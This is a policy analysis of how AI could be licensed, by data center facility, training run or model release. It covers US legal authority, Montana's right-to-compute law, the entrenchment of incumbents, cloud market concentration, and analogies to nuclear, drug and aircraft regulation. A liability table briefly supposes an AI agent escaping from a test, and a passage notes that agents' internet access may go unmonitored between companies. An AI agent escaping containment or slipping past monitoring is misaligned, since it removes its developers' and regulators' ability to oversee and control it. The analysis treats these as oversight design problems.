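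To restrict foreigners inside the United States, Commerce has to show that the company "released" technology to them. A customer who types a question sees only the answer, and Commerce's own regulations treat cloud computing as a service. Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can reconstruct source code from it. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law was inadequate. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that one customer sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have made the case moot.

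None of this supports a license for an American company that trains a model in Ohio for American customers, because nothing is exported unless the company employs foreign engineers who handle the parameters. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the president uses for sanctions, also depends on a foreign interest or threat. It has an exception for "informational materials", which Legion has argued covers Fable. These laws offer even less support for licensing a domestic data center, although they can support conditions on chips sold to data centers abroad.

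Recent Supreme Court decisions make it risky to base AI licensing on a broad reading of an old statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress for a climate rule that would have restructured the energy market. Under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI is a major question requiring clear authorization, because private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. Courts may also scrutinize national security claims. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the evidence for labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk "slim" and, according to the law firm Jones Walker, set aside the designation.

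Congress could solve most of these legal problems with a new statute that clearly created the license. The statute would not have to list every requirement, but the agency would need evidence for the rules it wrote. Mark and Scher estimate that rulemaking could take as much as 240 days, not including drafting: up to 90 for the White House to review a draft rule, 30 to 60 for public comment, and up to 90 for a final review. By the estimate discussed earlier, the computing needed for a given result halves in about that time. The delay would matter less for a facility license, because Congress could write its threshold and counting method into the statute. Standards for a safe model would need frequent revision, and each revision would give developers something new to challenge. Congress could shorten the rulemaking process or waive parts of it.

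### Property and the right to compute

Property law is the one area where a facility license is easier to challenge than a developer license. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and courts sometimes treat a regulation as a taking if it destroys enough of the property's value. A developer refused a release license still has its model, while a data center owner could have spent billions of dollars on a finished facility it isn't allowed to run. The owner would still find it hard to win, because it could sell the chips or run fewer of them. A law that gave existing sites time to comply would weaken the claim further. The agency should expect to give notice and a hearing before revoking either kind of license.

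Montana went beyond federal property law in 2025. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government limits on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) adds that the interest must be one the state can't achieve "through less restrictive means". In effect, Montana applies strict scrutiny to limits on hardware, which the First Amendment does not.

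A state facility license would have to pass this test, and so would a training license, since training uses computing. A license only for release would have a better chance of surviving, because it restricts what a developer does with a finished model. The state could argue that unlicensed training is not a "lawful purpose", but by that reasoning any ban would satisfy the law. No court is known to have interpreted the test. Montana's legislature could amend the statute, but Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) traces the right to the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution, which an ordinary law can't override.

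Other states have been slow to follow. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* said that New Hampshire would become the second state, after Montana, to enact such a law if it passed a similar bill. The bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. Ohio legislators have also introduced one.

These laws can't block a federal license. Data centers sell computing across state lines, so Congress could almost certainly regulate them under its power over interstate commerce, and a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. But Congress can't order state officials to carry out a federal program, so if Montana declined to help, the federal agency would have to send its own inspectors.

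## Which license is more likely to entrench incumbents?

A developer or model license is more likely to keep new AI laboratories out of the market, because the regulator has to judge applicants against vague safety standards. A facility license would be easier to qualify for, but it could strengthen a few cloud companies that own most of the world's AI chips and compete with some of the laboratories that rent from them.

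Licensing can protect established firms through the cost of complying, officials' discretion over whom to admit, and licensees' influence on the rules. Each needs its own remedy. For instance, exempting small companies lowers their costs but doesn't stop an official from favoring a licensee they hope to work for.

### The critics of 2023 and 2024

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he calls a license "an anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment". The FCC originally expected broadcasters to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but gradually weakened or dropped those expectations under pressure from the industry. Wheeler says the licensees' economic power became political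 power, which they used for their own benefit.

The comparison with broadcasting is limited. The FCC has to turn some applicants away because two radio stations can't use the same frequency in the same place without interfering with each other. AI models are not scarce in this way, as Wheeler points out, so an AI regulator could license every company that qualified. His account of how broadcasters gradually weakened their obligations is more relevant, because that could happen however many licenses an agency issued.

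Less than a month after Altman's testimony, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued more broadly in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and that this could make AI more dangerous. If thousands of applications relied on the same model, one security flaw would affect them all. Employers who used the same model to screen résumés might all reject the same candidate. A few companies would also greatly influence what people could discuss with a chatbot.

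They also argued that governments could not enforce a license because training was becoming so cheap. The two objections partly conflict, since a license that anyone can ignore doesn't give incumbents much protection. But both could be partly true if an honest startup gave up because it couldn't afford the license, while a reckless one trained its model in secret. Weak enforcement could then entrench incumbents against law-abiding competitors without making anyone safer.

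Some conditions that sound neutral would also exclude developers of open-weight models entirely. Microsoft's blueprint would require developers to monitor a covered model after release and to deploy it only in licensed data centers. A company that sells access to its model can do both, but one that publishes its model's parameters can't monitor the copies or control where people run them. Brookings describes open models as a way around the dominance of the largest companies, so a rule like this would remove some of the competition that incumbents now face.

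### The cost of complying

Microsoft already had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI when it endorsed licensing in 2023, and Smith wrote that it planned to expand the team. The company had reviewed about 600 sensitive uses of AI since 2019. A newcomer would have to build a team from scratch.

Assuming each person costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, 350 people would cost $105 million a year. But Microsoft's team covered a huge range of products, and a laboratory with one model might manage with 20 people, at $6 million a year. The table compares these costs with what different companies spend on computing.

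| Compliance staff | Yearly cost | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | $105 million | OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026, about $50 billion | 0.2% |
| 350 | $105 million | A $150 million training run, the 2024 estimate in *Certified Safe* | 70% |
| 20 | $6 million | The same $150 million run | 4% |
| 20 | $6 million | A $1 million run with the same result, projected for 2028 | 600% |

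The usual reply to the critics is that a high threshold would cover only companies that can easily afford to comply. Smith wanted to license only a small number of very advanced models. The table supports that reply for today's frontier developers, since a company that spends $150 million on one training run probably won't abandon it over another $6 million.

The last row shows how the reply could fail. If a legislature set a threshold based on dangerous capabilities and kept it there while training became cheaper, small companies would begin to reach it, and compliance could cost them several times as much as training. A fixed compute threshold would exempt companies that used more efficient methods, but cheaper chips would still bring others under the law. A threshold that rose with the frontier would protect newcomers better, but it would leave dangerous older capabilities unlicensed.

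The threshold matters even more under a facility license. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, a site at ControlAI's threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s would hold about $3.2 million worth of chips. Three people to handle security, inventory and customer checks would cost $900,000 a year, more than a quarter of the chips' value. A site at 10^20 FLOP/s would hold about $3.2 billion worth of chips, and even 50 compliance staff would cost less than 0.5% of that a year.

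The lower threshold might affect the owners of chips used to train models like Falcon, an open model that Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example. Falcon's developer trained it on 384 A100s for 60 days. At 40% utilization, that is about 2.5×10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of ControlAI's threshold for a training license. But together the chips could perform about 1.2×10^17 FLOP/s, so their owner would have needed a facility license.

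If a developer rents its chips, the owner pays for the facility license and can spread the cost over all its customers. A cloud company needs only one security program for a building, however many tenants it has. But each developer has to pay the full cost of its own developer license. A facility license is therefore probably cheaper for a startup that rents, provided the cloud market is competitive enough to keep the provider from charging more than the license costs.

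### Discretion over who gets in

Regulators could also keep a newcomer out by refusing its application or taking too long to decide. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that frontier AI is a poor fit for a system like new-drug approval in several respects, including the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about its risks. If legislators can't define precisely what makes a model safe, officials have to use their own judgment. They may then trust a newcomer less than a company whose previous models they have already examined.

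Delay would also hurt a newcomer more than an established company. A new laboratory that had reserved 29,000 H100s at an assumed price of $2 an hour each would pay about $1.4 million a day for them, so a 90-day wait for a training license would cost it about $125 million. An established company could use its chips to serve customers of its existing models while it waited.

Discretion doesn't always favor incumbents, though. The American restrictions of 2026 applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, while their competitors could keep selling. But they also created a privileged group of early users, and a small company that wanted to join that group had no published standard to meet.

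A facility license would leave less to judgment, because an inspector can check most of its conditions directly. Some conditions could still be vague, such as Microsoft's undefined "safety architecture". A licensed operator also has discretion of its own, because it decides which laboratories can rent the chips.

### Influence over the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. Microsoft promised to help governments set the threshold for licensing, write the requirements and enforce them, according to Smith. An agency with few experts of its own would have good reason to accept this help, but it would be letting a future licensee help decide who else needed a license and how hard it would be to get one.

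Narayanan and Kapoor thought the campaign for licensing was itself a form of capture. They expected licensed companies to gain still more power in policy debates, because the companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand AI's capabilities and risks.

OpenAI's later behavior is some evidence against a purely self-interested motive. By June 2026 it had more rivals to exclude than in 2023, yet its federal blueprint no longer included licensing. If it had wanted a license mainly to shut out competitors, it would probably have kept asking for one. But it may have concluded that a single federal law overriding state rules would suit it better, or that a licensing agency could delay its own releases, as officials did that month.

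Cloud companies would have as much reason to influence a facility license as AI developers would have to influence a developer license. But they would face stronger opposition, because their largest customers are laboratories that spend billions of dollars on computing and would resist rules that raised its price. A developer license would mostly harm companies that are small or not yet founded, which have few lobbyists. The public would also notice favors more easily under a facility license, because anyone can see that a regulator has changed a capacity threshold from 10^20 to 10^19 FLOP/s, while only insiders would notice that officials had become more lenient about what counts as adequate testing.

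### Renting from a competitor

Smith anticipated the worry that licensed data centers would give their owners too much power. He wrote that developers would have "several vendors from which to choose" and could also build their own data centers and qualify for a license.

There are several vendors. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports market shares for the largest, calculated by the research firm Synergy, and ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) adds figures for some smaller ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) identify some of the AI developers that rent from them.

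| Company | Share of cloud market, third quarter of 2026 | Developers that rent from it | Its own AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | Anthropic, OpenAI | Less advanced than Google's |
| Microsoft | 19% | OpenAI | Less advanced than Google's |
| Google | 16% | Anthropic, Meta | Google DeepMind |
| Oracle | 4% | OpenAI | None at the frontier |
| SpaceX | 3% | Anthropic, Google | SpaceXAI |
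| CoreWeave | 2% | OpenAI, Meta | None at the frontier |

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX all build models and rent out chips, and together they have 64% of the market. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A startup that rents from any of them could be paying a competitor or a competitor's shareholder.

Recent figures show the cloud market becoming less concentrated and ownership of AI chips becoming more concentrated. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 63% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2025, and a year later they had 61%. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at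 the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The two trends can coexist because one concerns cloud revenue and the other concerns chip ownership. Only about a third of cloud revenue comes from services specific to AI, while the ownership figure includes chips that companies keep for their own use. Meta, for example, owns a large number of chips but had no cloud business when Epoch AI described the market. Chip ownership is the better indicator of who would hold facility licenses, and cloud share roughly indicates who would rent out licensed capacity.

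A license could make the rental market much more concentrated if small providers failed to qualify. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. On the 2026 figures, the cloud market scores about 1,350. If only Amazon, Microsoft and Google got licenses and divided the market in their current proportions, it would score about 3,500. This is an extreme case, since Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave could probably meet any reasonable security standard.

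A licensed cloud company that also built models could harm tenants that compete with it. When chips were scarce, it could serve its own laboratory first or charge rivals more. It could use customer checks as a pretext for delaying a competitor's training run. If the law required it to report large runs, it would also have to collect information about when its rivals were training and how much computing they used. Cloud companies already have some of this information and power, but a license could give them a legal reason to use them and leave a mistreated tenant with fewer other providers to choose from.

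For now, cloud companies evidently want their rivals' business. Google rents chips to Anthropic and Meta, and SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google. The five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s in late 2025, roughly 39% of the world's total, which left plenty of capacity for others. Epoch AI warns that their share could rise greatly within a few years. A cloud company could then fill its data centers with its own work and a few large customers, and would lose little by turning a startup away.

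Smith's other option, building a data center, is realistic for very few newcomers. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. At the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold, the chips alone would cost $3.2 billion, and the building and its power supply would be extra. A startup could avoid that expense by training a 10^26 FLOP model at a smaller, unlicensed site, but under ControlAI's threshold that site would need a license too.

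### What competition authorities have found

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ended a long investigation of the cloud market in 2025, finding that competition was "not working well" (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). Since then, Amazon and Microsoft have made it easier for customers to leave. They have begun connecting their data centers with those of rivals, starting with Google, and stopped charging customers to move their data to a new provider. In October 2026, the CMA called these material steps and said more would follow.

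The authority still wants the two companies to remove other barriers to switching, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. It has not ruled out a formal cloud investigation. Microsoft welcomed what it called the authority's acknowledgment that Microsoft's position in cloud computing does not justify special regulation. In a separate case, the authority is examining whether Microsoft's software licensing leaves customers free to choose a cloud provider. It must decide by February 13, 2027, whether to bring Microsoft's business software under special rules, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

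The European Commission went further in June 2026, when it reached a preliminary decision that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers", services that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) explains that neither service met the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, but the Commission found they were the two largest cloud providers in the EU. The Commission planned to issue a final decision in November, though the date could slip, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026). UA.News' *EU prepares to designate Amazon and Microsoft cloud services as gatekeepers* reports that Microsoft responded by pointing to its earlier warnings about Google Cloud's growing influence.

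These findings support only part of the case against facility licenses. The authorities were mainly concerned that customers couldn't easily change cloud providers or combine services from several. They did not find that a cloud company had refused chips to a rival AI laboratory. But if switching is already difficult, a license that reduced the number of providers would make it harder.

### Evidence from other industries

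The closest evidence on licensed premises comes from American cement plants. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied how the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act affected companies' decisions to open, expand and close plants. He estimated that the amendments significantly raised the cost of entering the market, and that buyers and sellers of cement together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion as a result. In his model, existing companies gained from the rules because they faced fewer new competitors, whereas an ordinary estimate of compliance costs would have shown them losing money.

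Like a large data center, a cement plant costs a great deal to build, and its owner must satisfy regulators before using it. But cement is expensive to transport, so each plant competes mainly with others nearby. A laboratory can rent chips thousands of miles away, which makes it harder for one data center owner to exploit its position. The study therefore gives good reason to expect that a facility license would discourage some new data centers, but it is less useful for predicting how much prices would rise.

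Research on occupational licensing is more relevant to developer licenses than to facility licenses. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared the same occupations across states that license them to different degrees. They estimated that licensing an occupation raises its wages by about 15% and reduces the number of people working in it by about 29%. These estimates don't carry over directly to AI, because hundreds of thousands of people could become barbers if no license were required, but few companies could afford to train a frontier model even then. The effect on entry would become more relevant if training became cheap and the law still required a license.

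### Safeguards

The EU's rules for gatekeepers offer a model for protecting tenants. Once the Commission designates a cloud service, its owner has six months to comply with limits on locking in customers and favoring its own products, according to The Business Times. A licensing law could require data center owners to offer covered capacity to outside laboratories on the same terms as their own laboratories. It could also bar owners from sharing information from customer checks with their own researchers, and let rejected customers appeal to the regulator.

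Equal treatment would be hard to verify. A company might not charge its own laboratory a real price for chips, so officials would have nothing to compare with a tenant's bill unless the company kept separate accounts for its cloud business. Officials would also have to decide how to divide chips fairly when there aren't enough for everyone. Giving every customer the same share would satisfy few of them, while honoring the oldest contracts first would favor large laboratories that had reserved capacity years in advance.

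Tiered duties, like those in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, reduce the fixed cost for small companies, but they also relax the rules for a small company with a dangerous model. A legislature could instead keep the safety duties the same for every company and charge small companies lower fees. If an agency had to raise $100 million a year from 20 training applications, a flat fee would be $5 million per application, about 3% of the cost of a $150 million training run. A fee proportional to the amount of computing used would shift most of that burden to the largest developers.

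Public computing would let newcomers rent from a provider that doesn't compete with them. Smith argued in the 2023 blueprint that universities needed substantially more computing, and called for steps to expand their access. The chips alone for a government cluster of 29,000 H100s would cost about $900 million, and the cluster could complete one training run of 10^26 FLOP every 100 days. University researchers could use it to test licensed companies' safety claims, but not to compete at the frontier, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

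Conflict-of-interest rules address influence rather than cost. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework included strict rules for the oversight body's staff. A law could also bar officials from joining a licensee for, say, two years after leaving the agency. But many of the people who know enough to judge a frontier model work for the companies that build them, and some would refuse a government job on those terms. Guha and colleagues suggest depending less on such specialists by using incident reports and government-supervised outside audits, which would let officials check companies' claims without greatly expanding the agency. The auditors would need conflict-of-interest rules too, especially if the companies they examined chose and paid them.

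## Can the two be combined?

A government could license both data centers and the developers that use them, as Microsoft and ControlAI proposed. American regulators already approve premises separately from people or products in nuclear power and aviation, and they once did so for biological medicines. In AI, the combination works best when different companies own the data center and the model, because each then keeps records that the other can't alter.

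### Nuclear plants and their operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each commercial reactor and, separately, the people who operate it. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing*, about 3,600 people hold active licenses for power reactors and 350 for research and test reactors. The NRC's *Reactor Operator Licensing* describes two grades: reactor operators, who work the controls, and senior operators, who supervise them. Both have to pass a written exam and an operating test.

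The company that runs the plant trains candidates for operator licenses and certifies that they are ready, according to the NRC's *Licensing Process*. The NRC still examines them, which matters because a company short of staff might be tempted to certify a weak candidate. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a license expires after six years, and operators at power reactors must take part in drug and alcohol testing.

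The plant license covers dangers that an exam could not reveal, such as a corroded pipe or a faulty backup generator, while the operator's license covers whether whoever is on the night shift would know what to do if the pipe burst.

In March 2026 the NRC relaxed this system for some new designs in which operators' mistakes are less dangerous. If a plant can control an accident without human action, it can use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes the same change.

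Good data center security makes a model harder to steal, but it doesn't stop a customer from asking the model for help with a weapon and getting the answer through the same connection as everyone else. A facility license therefore can't replace a license for the developer.

A reactor also stays where the NRC inspected it, while a model can be copied to another site with the original left in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second could transfer in less than three minutes.

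### Why the FDA merged its two licenses

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to require two licenses for each biological medicine, such as a vaccine, blood product or antibody. A product license covered the medicine, and an establishment license covered the place where the manufacturer made it. The establishment license was meant to catch problems that tests of the finished medicine might miss, such as a virus in donated blood.

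In 1996, the FDA dropped the separate establishment application for four groups of products, including most therapeutic antibodies and medicines made with recombinant DNA. The FDA's *Elimination of Establishment License Application* (1996) explains that better laboratory methods had made it easier to judge these products by testing them. The agency kept the application for blood because tests might not detect an infection, and for vaccines partly because doctors give them to healthy people.

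Congress wrote a single license into law in 1997, and two years later the FDA extended it to all biological medicines, including blood and vaccines. The agency wanted to reduce paperwork and bring the process closer to the one for ordinary drugs. FDA's *Biological Products Regulated Under Section 351 of the Public Health Service Act* (1999) gives the example of a company that makes four blood products at three locations. Changing how it irradiated them required 12 supplements under the old system and one under the new. The FDA expected paperwork for each combined application to fall by about 10%.

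The FDA still inspected facilities after the merger. It still had to find that the medicine was safe, pure and potent, and that the facility met standards for keeping it so. But inspectors now reviewed much of the information about the building on site, before approval, instead of reading it in an application. For example, a company no longer had to send in its floor plans, but had to have them ready for the inspector.

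Congress later replaced a requirement to inspect every two years with a schedule based on risk. The FDA's *Removal of Certain Time of Inspection and Duties of Inspector Regulations* (2019) brought the agency's rules into line and left its inspection powers unchanged. One public commenter objected that leaving companies unsupervised for years would be dangerous. The agency replied that fewer visits to low-risk sites would free inspectors for higher-risk ones.

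In 1996 the FDA applied a test that is also useful for AI, which is whether officials can find a product's faults by examining the finished product. With AI models they often can't, because developers keep discovering new abilities and problems after release. In that respect a model is more like donated blood than an antibody, so a regulator should also examine how and where the developer trained it. The 1999 merger shows that a regulator can do this with one application, provided that it must still approve both the model and the site.

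A medicine factory can also spoil one batch of a good product, but copies of a model are identical unless someone changes them. An AI inspector would therefore worry less about bad copies than about who could steal, alter or secretly run a good one.

### Aircraft, factories and airlines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, a production certificate for the manufacturer's system for building it, and a separate certificate for the airline that flies it. A production certificate covers faults that a review of the design can't find. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight because the factory had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that hold the panel in place. In response, the FAA refused to let Boeing increase production of the MAX. The airline's certificate covers how it maintains its aircraft and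 trains its crews.

*Certified Safe*, which adapts the aircraft type certificate to models, treats the approval of data centers as a form of production certification. Data center approval would have to involve different checks from aircraft production certification. An inspector with access to a model's file could confirm in minutes that it was unchanged by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with that of the approved version, a check that has no equivalent for aircraft.

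Copies of an AI model are much harder to track than aircraft. The FAA can ground a particular aircraft by its serial number. A developer may have thousands of copies running at once and others in storage, and an inspector who has checked one knows nothing about the rest.

The airline certificate resembles a release license because both cover the company that offers the service to the public. In AI that company is usually also the developer, whereas airlines don't build their own aircraft.

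### Dividing the duties

Gregory Smith, whose example of Microsoft and OpenAI appeared at the start, would use separate licenses to set safety conditions for each stage of a model's life. The license holders and most of the conditions in the table are his. The reports combine ideas from several of the proposals described above.

| | Facility license | Training license | Release license |
|---|---|---|---|
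| Holder | Microsoft | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Main conditions | Secure buildings and hardware | Limits on who can reach the parameters, precautions against disloyal staff, tests during training | Evidence that the model behaves safely, monitoring of how people use it |
| Reports to the regulator | Chips, large customers, computing used | Planned run, sites, test results, security failures | Incidents, new abilities, where copies are running |

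Smith also describes a simpler arrangement, in which a developer gets one license before it starts and must meet further conditions at each stage to keep it. That would be close to the FDA's system, but the data center's owner would have no license of its own to lose.

*Certified Safe* connects the licenses by having the training authorization list the data centers the developer may use. The regulator could examine each site for each run, or certify it in advance up to a certain security level, depending on what kind of attacker it could resist, from a moderately determined thief to a foreign government's hackers. If five developers wanted to use the same three sites, examining each site for each developer would take 15 reviews, while advance certification would take three.

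The more capable the developer expected its model to be, the more secure the site would have to be. If tests during training showed the model improving faster than forecast, the site might need stronger security before the run could continue. Similar rules would apply to any other place where the developer stored the model, and to employees' login details. The final approval could also set security requirements for the sites that served the model to customers.

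A law could not demand the highest level of security immediately. Using a five-level scale developed at RAND, a research organization, Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. If a law had required the fourth level that year, nobody could have legally trained a covered model.

Belfield's condition that companies submit to oversight before they accumulate large numbers of advanced chips would help enforce both facility and developer licenses, because a company that broke the terms of either would risk losing its next shipment. The condition would have to cover rented chips too, or a developer could refuse oversight and rent from a cloud company. It would also do little about chips a company already had.

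Belfield would apply the same idea to countries. A new international agency would certify each country's licensing system, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. This would address the main weakness of a national facility license, that a developer can move its computing abroad. The concentrated supply chain makes the plan more practical than it sounds. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the international nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He concedes that major improvements in distributed training would make the case for his plan much weaker.

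### A training run at three sites

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1.5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. It will do 9×10^25 on its own campus and 3×10^25 at each of two cloud companies, Cloud A and Cloud B. It will later serve the model to customers from a fourth site, owned by another company. The law requires a license for training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

No single site would perform enough operations to reach that threshold. At 40% utilization, the campus would need about 26,300 H100s, or 2.6×10^19 FLOP/s, and the developer would rent about 8,800 H100s from each cloud company. With a facility threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, the campus would not need a license, and the two cloud companies would need one only if the chips used by their other customers brought them above the threshold. A combined law should therefore follow *Certified Safe* and require certification of every site named in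 a training license, whatever its size.

Before training, the developer would tell the regulator about all three sites and how much computing it planned to do at each. The regulator would check that each site was secure enough for the expected model. If Cloud B fell short, it would have to improve its security, or the developer would have to move that part of the run.

During training, the cloud companies would report each month how much computing the developer had used. Suppose Cloud B's total came to 4.5×10^25 FLOP, when the developer had declared 3×10^25. Part of the run might have failed and restarted from a saved copy. But the extra 1.5×10^25 FLOP could also have trained a second model, large enough to need its own license under ControlAI's threshold. The regulator would need the cloud's records to notice the discrepancy and the developer's records to explain it.

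The regulator would have no outside records for the campus, where 60% of the training took place, so it would have to take its own measurements there.

Once the model had passed its tests, the developer would get a release license that named the fourth site. That site's operator can't normally see which model a customer is running, so it would ask the regulator to confirm the license before providing the chips. Training programs save the model at intervals, so the two clouds might still hold versions from the last days of the run that were almost as capable as the finished one. The developer would also have to delete these copies or keep them as secure as the finished model.

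The table suggests who should be liable if one of them missed a breach.

| Missed breach | Who should have noticed | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains an undeclared model at Cloud B | Cloud B, then the regulator when it compared the reports | The developer, and Cloud B if its reports were wrong or missing |
| A thief copies the model through a flaw in Cloud A's network | Cloud A | Cloud A, and the developer if it had left the parameters unencrypted |
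| An AI agent escapes from a test on the campus | The developer | The developer, as holder of both licenses |
| The fourth site keeps running the model after the regulator revokes its license | The site's operator, once the regulator had told it | The developer immediately, the operator from the time it was told |

The FDA has a simpler rule. Since 1996 one company has been able to apply for a license even if other companies own the factories, and those factories don't need licenses of their own. The applicant takes responsibility for all of them, and the FDA has said it will hold applicants responsible when contractors break manufacturing rules, according to *ELA elimination final rule drops "well characterized" definition*, an article in the pharmaceutical trade publication Pink Sheet. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer would answer to the regulator for a theft at Cloud A and could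 try to recover the cost from Cloud A under their contract.

Officials would always know which company to pursue, and the developer would have a strong reason to choose its data centers carefully. But a cloud company that faced no penalty itself would have less reason to report a valuable customer. Contract factories must follow the FDA's manufacturing rules even though they need no license. Cloud companies should likewise keep their own duties to secure their sites and report accurately.

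The regulator might also be at fault, for instance if it received Cloud B's figures and never compared them with the developer's. Anyone harmed as a result would find it hard to sue the regulator, because federal law protects agencies from many claims over how they use their discretion. Congress could instead require an independent review after every serious incident.

### When one company owns both

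If the developer trains and serves the whole model on its own campus, it holds all three licenses, and the site's records are no longer independent evidence. Managers who wanted to hide a second model could leave it out of both the developer's report and the data center's. The facility license would still require locks, guards and network logs.

The regulator would have to check for itself, using meters, unannounced visits and the random chip tests that Belfield suggests. The NRC has a similar difficulty with companies that train their own reactor operators, so it gives the exam itself.

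Sales records would also help. If the developer declared 26,300 H100s but the supplier had recorded shipping it 40,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 13,700. This works less well for Google, which designs many of its own AI chips, so the records would have to come from the factory that made them.

When the same company runs the site and develops the model, separate applications would add work without giving the regulator a second source of information. The regulator could accept a single application, as the FDA does, and spend the time saved on inspections.

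Separate ownership doesn't guarantee independence either. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so it could lose money by reporting a problem that delayed OpenAI's next model. A law could reduce the temptation to withhold information by requiring usage figures to go to the regulator automatically, so that the operator couldn't choose what to report.

### Arguments against combining them

Two licenses can make companies prove the same thing twice. Many manufacturers told the FDA that separate applications for the product and the establishment added substantially to the cost of getting a medicine licensed. An AI developer with three models at four sites could have the same trouble as the blood company and file 12 amendments to change how it encrypted its parameters, when a single amendment could cover them all. But the FDA expected combining the applications to save only about 10% of the paperwork,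 and an application took around 1,600 hours to prepare. Most of the work was evidently collecting evidence, which a company would need under any system that examined both the product and the premises.

A more serious objection is that each license holder may assume that someone else is checking. A cloud company might host a model without reviewing it because the regulator had approved the developer, and the developer might skip its own security review because the regulator had certified the cloud. The server that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet shows how this could happen. It was the developer's software, but in a rented data center it would have run on another company's machines and network, and each company could have thought the other was monitoring it. The law, or the contract between the companies, would have to name one of them as responsible for each such system.

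Combining licenses could also slow decisions. If a regulator took 60 days to approve a site, 90 to approve a training run and 60 to approve a release, a developer that had to apply for each approval in turn would spend 210 days waiting. Certifying sites in advance would remove the first 60. *Certified Safe* proposes that the developer and the regulator agree on the release tests during training, which would save more time. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator, and warns that a sprawling set of rules could halt progress unnecessarily.

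Nuclear power is the usual example of licensing going wrong. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* says that only two reactors began operating in nearly 40 years under the previous process, which the think tank considers inefficient. High construction costs also held back new plants. The NRC had written its rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water, and companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. The need for exemptions is a reason not to base a facility license on one kind of chip or building, but it is little evidence for or against licensing plants and operators separately.

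The delay would probably be worse if two agencies shared the work. Smith considers both the Commerce Department, which has experience with export controls on chips, and the Energy Department, which runs some of the world's most powerful computers and guards nuclear secrets. If Energy licensed the data centers and Commerce the models, a developer would have to wait for both, and in an emergency each might wait for the other to act. If Congress did divide the work, it could let either department by itself halt a training run and require both to agree before the run resumed.
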